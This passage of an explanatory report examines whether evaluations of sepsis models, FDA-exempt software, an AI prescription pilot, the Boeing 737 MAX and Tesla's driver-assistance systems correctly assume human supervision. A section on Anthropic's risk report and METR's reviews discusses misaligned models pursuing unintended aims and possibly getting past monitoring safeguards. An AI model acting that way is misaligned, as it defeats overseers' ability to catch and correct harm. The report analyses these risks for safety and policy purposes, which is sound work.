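Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in the first version of Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, and evaluated the model's scores using three different cut-off times.

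| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the formal onset | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the onset and before any relevant test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Evaluators had usually used the second cut-off, but in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the formal onset. The model is meant to give early warning, and a warning comes too late if a doctor is already treating the patient. The 0.62 measured how well the model and the doctors' orders together predicted which patients would meet the formal definition of sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance.

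Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the record contains less information of every kind, which makes prediction harder. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians had done.

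The strictest cut-off may also be too strict. Doctors sometimes order a lactate test as part of a standard set, without suspecting sepsis in particular, and an alert after such a test could still be useful. When the researchers counted all predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. That is still poor, so the Michigan doctors probably learned very little from the first version.

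*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to Houston emergency departments in 2023. Among the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, half did so only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, setting the alert threshold in each system so that the model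 flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before formal onset | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Median warning before that order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

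The drop that ruined the first version's results has almost disappeared in the second, which beat the first in all four systems whether the evaluation stopped at the formal onset of sepsis or at the clinicians' first order. The warning times are medians for the septic patients whom the model flagged, and individual times varied widely. In Oregon, a quarter of these patients got essentially no warning before the clinicians' first order.

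Clinicians' judgement also affects the results because it helps determine who counts as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure, a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis and so never give antibiotics, the patient counts as not having had it. A model's alert for that patient would count as false, even though hospitals want alerts for the cases clinicians miss.

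The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the patient then meets the definition of sepsis and the alert looks correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the hospitals switched versions, so this probably didn't happen often. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may include the same effect.

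Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the model silently on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. Staff never saw the scores, so the alerts couldn't influence treatment. Counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference to the AUROC, which supports the finding from the four health systems.

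The exception was the lactate test. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.75 before the first lactate order, compared with 0.89 overall. Leakage could explain some of this drop. But a second measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when more patients have sepsis, went up, so the calculation may have covered a sicker group of patients who are harder to tell apart.

A silent test like this one resembles a benchmark because nobody acts on the output, but it doesn't measure the model's unaided performance. The model had access to test results and drug records that existed only because clinicians had examined the patient. If a hospital cut staff because the model was good at detecting sepsis, the model would lose some of that information.

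### What the scores mean for a nurse

Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, the government uses SEP-1 to judge the quality of hospital care, and public health officials use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is. For each definition, the last column below uses the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

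| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A nurse can therefore respond to an alert that is correct by one definition of sepsis and false by another. The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1, but fewer than 7% of the patients it flagged had sepsis by that definition, because so few patients meet it. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare a condition is, but a nurse's workload depends heavily on it. With the Sepsis-3 threshold, the model would have flagged about 42,000 visits in less than six months, and about 4,800 of those involved sepsis.

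The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours also varied by hospital unit. It was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care is very ill, which makes patients with sepsis harder to pick out.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe a further weakness in all the figures for whole visits. They ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area and graded it in two ways. The common method gives each patient a single score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. The other method checks every hour whether the patient's recent scores correctly indicated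 sepsis in the next eight hours, and it gave an AUROC of 0.62.

The first method favors the model. If a patient triggers five false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, none of the five count against the model. Patients without sepsis also have little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay is 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because nurses see alerts one at a time. It gave 24 false alerts for every true one, whereas the per-patient method gave 6. At the hourly method's rate, a nurse who answered two alerts per shift would see a true one about every 12 shifts. With true alerts this rare, even a careful nurse would miss more of them, as in the earlier signal detection example. The per-patient figure is still useful for other decisions, such as which patients to put on a watch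 list for their whole stay.

The 0.62 probably understates performance at many hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version, which nobody had retrained on local patients. The other two teams graded the retrained version prediction by prediction and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours. Even then, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours.

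Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts. However, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm at noon can suppress an important warning at four o'clock, so hospitals should check which warnings a mute hides.

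None of these studies shows whether the second version helps patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study of Epic's models had found a possible improvement in patients' outcomes. After a hospital introduced alerts, sepsis patients' odds of dying there fell by 44%. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more watchful for sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

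### Software that a doctor can check

American law relies on the supervisor to decide which medical software needs regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

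- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The guidance also lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff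 as a device.

Doctors need information as well as time to judge software's advice. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the software flag missing data. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the program doesn't show the doctor which information in the patient's record it used or what most influenced its advice, so the FDA still considers it a device.

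There is a good case for this test. A doctor who can see which guideline a program is applying to a patient can treat the program like a textbook, which doesn't need FDA approval. The test gives makers a reason to explain their software. It also takes into account that a supervisor needs time as well as authority, much as a driver needs enough time to take over.

But doctors who are able to review advice may not do so. The exemption depends on specified supervision, namely what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't ask them to measure how often doctors do so in practice or how many errors they catch. The agency is itself concerned about automation bias, which it says gets worse when people must act urgently, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment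 weren't dealing with emergencies.

Software companies' lawyers have criticised the test from the other side. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. The agency could now cite much better evidence that the bias exists, including randomised trials, but that evidence doesn't show that urgent decisions are the right place to draw the line. The line is also vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

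Explaining a program's score could either solve or worsen the problem of label leakage. Suppose a sepsis program lists a recent antibiotic order as a reason for a high score. A careful doctor will realise that the score partly reflects a colleague's suspicion of sepsis. A hurried one may take the score as independent confirmation of that suspicion and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

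### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes that American doctors use to report their services for payment. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three categories according to its output and the role of that output in care. The categories describe how much a program does and how much it leaves to the doctor.

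Assistive software points out relevant data but doesn't calculate a new measure or draw a conclusion, so a doctor has to interpret what it found. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to others. A sepsis score would presumably be augmentative. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the previous edition, gave a form of retinal imaging as an example of autonomous software.

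"Autonomous" does not mean unsupervised, however. The AMA divides the category into three levels:

- At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor has to accept or reject it.
- At level II, the software gives the doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens.
- At level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Doctors review the results, typically over many treatments.

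If the doctor is too busy to respond, a level I recommendation has no effect, but a level III treatment goes ahead. Level I is safer when the software is wrong, and level III may be safer when a delay would harm the patient.

The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* says that precise terms help doctors understand how much oversight a program needs. The labels do this only in part because, like the driving levels, they describe the supervisor's intended role, not how carefully anyone performs it. The AMA can also change that role even if the software stays the same. The 2025 edition required a doctor to interpret and report the output of augmentative software. The revised definition drops that explicit requirement and says the doctor's work is typically part of another service.

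### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial of software from the company Doctronic that does more than advise doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the trial the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system can renew 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed them.

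State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to refill prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

The supervision changes as the trial proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review the decisions afterwards, according to Healthesystems' summary of the plan. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor. In the AMA's terms, the first phase resembles level I and the second is closer to level III. Utah described the system as autonomous from the start, although in the first phase it can't renew anything without a doctor. In that phase, it resembles a level 4 self-driving prototype with a test driver on board.

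Results from the first five months came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, which means they disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6.5% of all cases. In the second phase, renewals like these could reach the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them.

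A doctor might object for a minor reason or be wrong, so the 6.5% disagreement rate isn't the rate of dangerous errors. But the true rate of disagreement could also be higher, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation the system had already made, which can lead people to agree too easily. A better test would have independent doctors decide each case before seeing the recommendation. Utah's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review.

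*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the state's medical board wanted the trial stopped. The size of the first phase, 250 patients, gives some reason for caution. By the calculation used for the robotaxis' incident-free miles, even a perfect record in that phase would be consistent with a serious error in one in 83 patients.

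## Investigations, court rulings and outside reviews of makers' claims

Utah's medical board raised its objections while the prescription trial was still running. More often, outsiders examine a maker's assumptions about supervision only after an accident or a complaint, when they can compare what the supervisor did with what the maker expected.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case involves MCAS, a non-AI program on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that could lower the plane's nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It needed only one of the plane's two sensors to indicate that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered it again five seconds later.

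Boeing had to rate the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't, and chose "major", the second-lowest of four ratings. That rating covers failures that add to the crew's workload or make the plane harder to control. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes the assumptions behind Boeing's choice. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The main steps in that procedure are to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

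Boeing's rating of how dangerous a fault was determined how strict the design requirements were, much as a controllability rating does for cars under ISO 26262. If Boeing had expected pilots to respond late or wrongly, it would have had to rate the fault as more dangerous and protect against it better.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the tests didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. In a real plane, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Airline crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots faced, and work out which checklist came first.

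The sensor failed in this way on three flights.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several automatic movements, cut power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 automatic movements, but not the last few completely | Crashed, killing 189 |
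| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Cut power after the second automatic movement, but apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | Crashed, killing 157 |

None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed, according to the NTSB. The Ethiopian crew had more guidance than the others. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had told pilots to cut power to the motor and leave it off. The crew cut the power, but the plane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

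A rating that depends on pilots is valid only if they respond correctly nearly every time. One crew did save the plane, which shows that pilots could respond correctly, but not that they would do so often enough. In Boeing's defence, FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models.

Most of the seven recommendations therefore went beyond this one plane. The investigators asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure and to reduce the harm when pilots don't act as expected. They also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

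The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the plane's MCAS flight-control software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too steeply. Pilots also got new training, but the redesign left them with less to correct.

### Unexpected moves by Full Self-Driving

Tesla says Full Self-Driving (FSD) requires a fully attentive driver. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether some of the system's moves come so suddenly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars. The opening notice lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

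In 25 of the reports, a car using FSD ran a red light or otherwise handled one wrongly. Some of these cars stopped properly, then set off while the light was still red. A car pulling away at a normal 2 metres per second squared would be about 7 metres past the stop line after 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review. A driver with a foot over the brake could stop it sooner. But most of the studies behind that average warned drivers, and some owners complained that FSD gave no warning.

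Investigators thought the fault might be repeatable because several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since taken action there. A fault that recurs at one junction is hard to blame on a few careless drivers, although more careful drivers might still have prevented the incidents.

It is less clear how closely drivers supervised the cars. Most of the 58 incidents ended without a crash, perhaps because the driver braked or because nobody was coming the other way. Many of the reports are owners' complaints, and an owner who took over easily has less reason to complain. NHTSA opened the inquiry as a preliminary evaluation, its first formal stage, which is not a finding that the cars are defective.

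### Warnings in sun glare and dust

NHTSA has escalated an older inquiry, which it opened in October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using FSD had met poor visibility from sun glare, dust or other conditions. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras couldn't see well enough and warn the driver.

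By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

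Tesla says the driver must watch the road whether or not the car gives a warning. A driver can often see a vehicle that the cameras miss, so some of these crashes may also have involved inattention. But the driver can't tell whether the cameras have detected that vehicle. In ordinary conditions FSD brakes for the car ahead, and someone who has watched it do so hundreds of times will naturally wait a moment for it to brake again. Without a timely warning, that wait may use up all the time the driver had to react.

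Tesla started improving the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the government. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data, so there may have been more than nine.

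In March, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's "full self-driving" mode to an engineering analysis, which covers more than 3 million cars. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

### A driver's override in Katy, Texas

Sometimes the human supervisor's own action contributes to the failure. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

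The car's data confirm that the driver had engaged FSD, but also show that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the car crashed at more than 70 mph. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right.

A count of crashes with FSD in use would include this one, though Tesla could fairly object that the driver had taken control of the speed. The crash may belong under errors the supervisor adds in the earlier equation. But the data include only what the driver did with the pedal, not why. The driver may have pressed the wrong pedal while trying to correct the car, or may have wanted to go faster, and preventing each mistake might require a different change to the car. Investigators would also need to know whether FSD would have made the turn if the driver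 had done nothing.

The safety board's July summary is preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA opened a separate special investigation of the crash.

### The Benavides verdict

In the Benavides case, a jury had to decide how to divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

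Tesla required drivers to pay attention while using Autopilot, but McGee wasn't looking at the road. Tesla argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did. It also pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. McGee accepted some blame but testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made such inattention more likely by letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had praised the technology in ways that encouraged people to rely on it. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot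 had helped make drivers inattentive.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

Tesla then asked for a new trial or a much smaller award, arguing that the verdict contradicted basic Florida law and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla said it would appeal. Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* adds that Tesla believes a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs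 dispute this reading.

The 33% is the share of responsibility the jury assigned to the maker, not an estimate of how many such crashes better driver monitoring would have prevented. Another jury might have divided the blame differently. But under this verdict, the maker's instructions to drivers did not free it from all responsibility. A court may hold a maker partly responsible, even when the driver plainly broke the rules, if the maker could foresee that drivers would stop watching and its design or marketing made this more likely.

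### California's ruling on product names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". This was a simpler question than those in crash cases, because the DMV didn't have to decide what caused a crash. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers, in its manuals and on its website, to stay attentive.

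An administrative law judge sided with the DMV, which adopted the decision in December 2025. The judge found that a buyer could reasonably take "Full Self-Driving Capability" to mean that the car could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, which was untrue. The name in effect implied less supervision than the manual required. The judge did not need to measure how many drivers had stopped paying attention because of the name.

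The judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving, and then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there. This avoided the sales suspension, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

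The new name is an improvement because it makes clear that the car needs supervision, but it doesn't indicate how closely buyers have to watch or how quickly they may have to react. The ruling didn't require any change to how the car drives or monitors its driver.

### Automation that people were performing

Tesla's customers know that a driver is behind the wheel, but two American companies got into trouble because investors did not know how much work people were doing.

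Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for drive-throughs and said that it removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention. Workers abroad listened to customers and entered or corrected their orders. Bloomberg had reported in 2023, based on Presto's filings, that these workers helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

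A restaurant may have received what it wanted from Presto, since its own staff did not have to take the orders. The share of orders the system got right could also have been accurate as a measure of supervised performance. The claim misled investors because they were estimating future costs. Software that works alone costs little more to run in a thousand restaurants than in a hundred, but a system that needs a worker for most orders needs more workers as it grows.

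Nate offered an app that was supposed to let users buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human help except in unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, and the SEC brought a civil case. They alleged that the real rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere filled in the order forms by hand. If the allegations are true, the workers were doing the job themselves, with almost no automated work to supervise.

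Companies can use remote workers without deceiving anyone. A new service may need people to handle difficult cases and provide examples for training the software, and Waymo openly employs remote staff. Companies get into trouble when they call a task automated but don't say how often a person does it. Customers can't tell from a correct order or a delivered parcel whether a person did the work.

Too few human supervisors can be as much of a problem as too many hidden ones. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a former Tesla manager sued the company in July 2026 after being fired. The lawsuit accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. If a court found this to be true, saying that the cars had safety operators would have implied more supervision than there was.

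### Why Anthropic's models were low-risk

Most of the cases so far began with an accident or a complaint, but some AI companies now let outsiders examine their safety claims before anything has gone badly wrong. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered, among other dangers, whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). It rated this risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

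Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several separate arguments for a low risk rating. One is that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities. Another is that testing would probably have revealed severe misalignment. A third is that the company's safeguards, which include monitoring its models' work and reviewing code changes, would probably stop many of the harms a misaligned model might attempt.

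Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

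Anthropic and its reviewers therefore agreed on the rating but not on all the reasons for it. The reasons matter because they determine how long the rating will last. In a simple hypothetical model, the risk is the product of three numbers:

risk = chance that a model attempts serious harm × chance that it is capable of it × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it

Suppose the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the model could succeed is 1 in 100, and the safeguards stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The risk is then 5 in a million. If a better model could succeed half the time and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 250 in a million. To bring it back down to 5 in a million, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of such attempts instead of half.

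In practice, capability and safeguards aren't independent, since a more capable model might also be better at getting past the safeguards. But the example shows why limited capability is only a temporary reason for safety. A company that has relied on limited capability can't carry the same rating over to its next model, even if it supervises that model in the same way. A rating based on strong safeguards might have survived a moderate improvement in the model.

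The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they judged the company's argument and did not test its safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that a team from METR is starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, partly because it can't publish everything that matters for safety. METR will publish its findings.

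Another part of Anthropic's February risk report covers AI systems that automate research, and it called the risk from them very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It is useful to survey people who work with a model every day, but the answers of 16 employees of the company that built it are weak evidence for ruling out a catastrophe.

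METR had extensive non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because such a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger precautions before the danger becomes serious.

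### Cases without a denominator

Investigators choose most of their cases because something went wrong, so those cases can't show how often supervision succeeds. As with the hypothetical Systems A and B, two carmakers could have the same number of crashes under investigation even if drivers caught 99% of the failures in one company's cars and only 10% in the other's.

Investigators rarely study cases in which supervision succeeded. They looked closely at the Lion Air crew that landed safely, but only after the same plane crashed on its next flight. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, that crew's response would probably have received far less attention, even though it is the best evidence that pilots could handle the fault.

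Fortune (2025) reports that many similar lawsuits against Tesla had been dismissed or settled before they reached a jury. Judges dismiss weak claims, and companies have reason to settle when the evidence looks bad for them, so the few verdicts may not be typical of crashes or even of lawsuits.

Outsiders may also know too little about each case. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which, according to federal filings, Autopilot or FSD was engaged. The public versions of the filings are redacted, so they omit much of what readers would need to know, including how closely the drivers were supervising.

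A few cases can be enough to disprove an assumption. Boeing's rating assumed that trained crews would recognise the fault and respond at once. Three crews faced it and none responded that way, which showed that the assumption was unsafe even without a count of all 737 flights.

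## How an evaluation should state the supervision it assumed

Investigators could test Boeing's assumption about pilots because the plane's safety assessment explicitly relied on it. Readers of a benchmark score or a crash rate often have no statement of the assumed human supervision to check. Medical researchers have the most detailed rules for writing such a statement, and some laws now require a system's makers to explain who is supposed to supervise it.

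### Reporting rules in medicine

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Under their extension, CONSORT-AI, researchers state what expertise and training users needed and how the system's output contributed to decisions. They should report any difference between how users made decisions and what the trial's protocol specified, and so compare the specified supervision with the actual supervision. They should also analyse the system's errors or explain why they didn't. Without these details, readers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the software or from a user who departed from the instructions. Journal editors told Liu and colleagues that such details were often missing from the trial reports the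 editors received.

A second guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers small early studies in which a system's advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) based it on the views of 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Clinicians who use the system count as study participants, as the patients do. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained these users, how the system presented its output, and who made the final decision. They should also report how closely users kept to the intended use, how often and why users disagreed with the system, whether anyone could correct its errors, and how users' performance changed with practice. Reasons for disagreement would have helped in Goh and colleagues' trial, whose scores couldn't show whether physicians had written poor prompts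 or rejected good advice.

Neither guideline requires researchers to try more than one level of supervision. Vasey and colleagues made comparison groups optional because early studies are usually too small to measure effectiveness. The usual comparison is with clinicians who have no AI system, which doesn't show how the system would do with less supervision. The team dropped only two items after the first survey of experts, both on economic assessment, and the final checklist has no item on how long supervision takes.

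*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, lists both guidelines as current. It also lists the newer STARD-AI, which covers diagnostic accuracy studies and doesn't replace either. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* urges researchers to document from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, instead of waiting until they have established that its predictions are accurate.

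Vasey and colleagues warn that following a checklist doesn't make a study good. Researchers could faithfully report that their users had no training and ignored half the alerts, but a reader would then know that the result came from poor supervision.

### What European and British law requires

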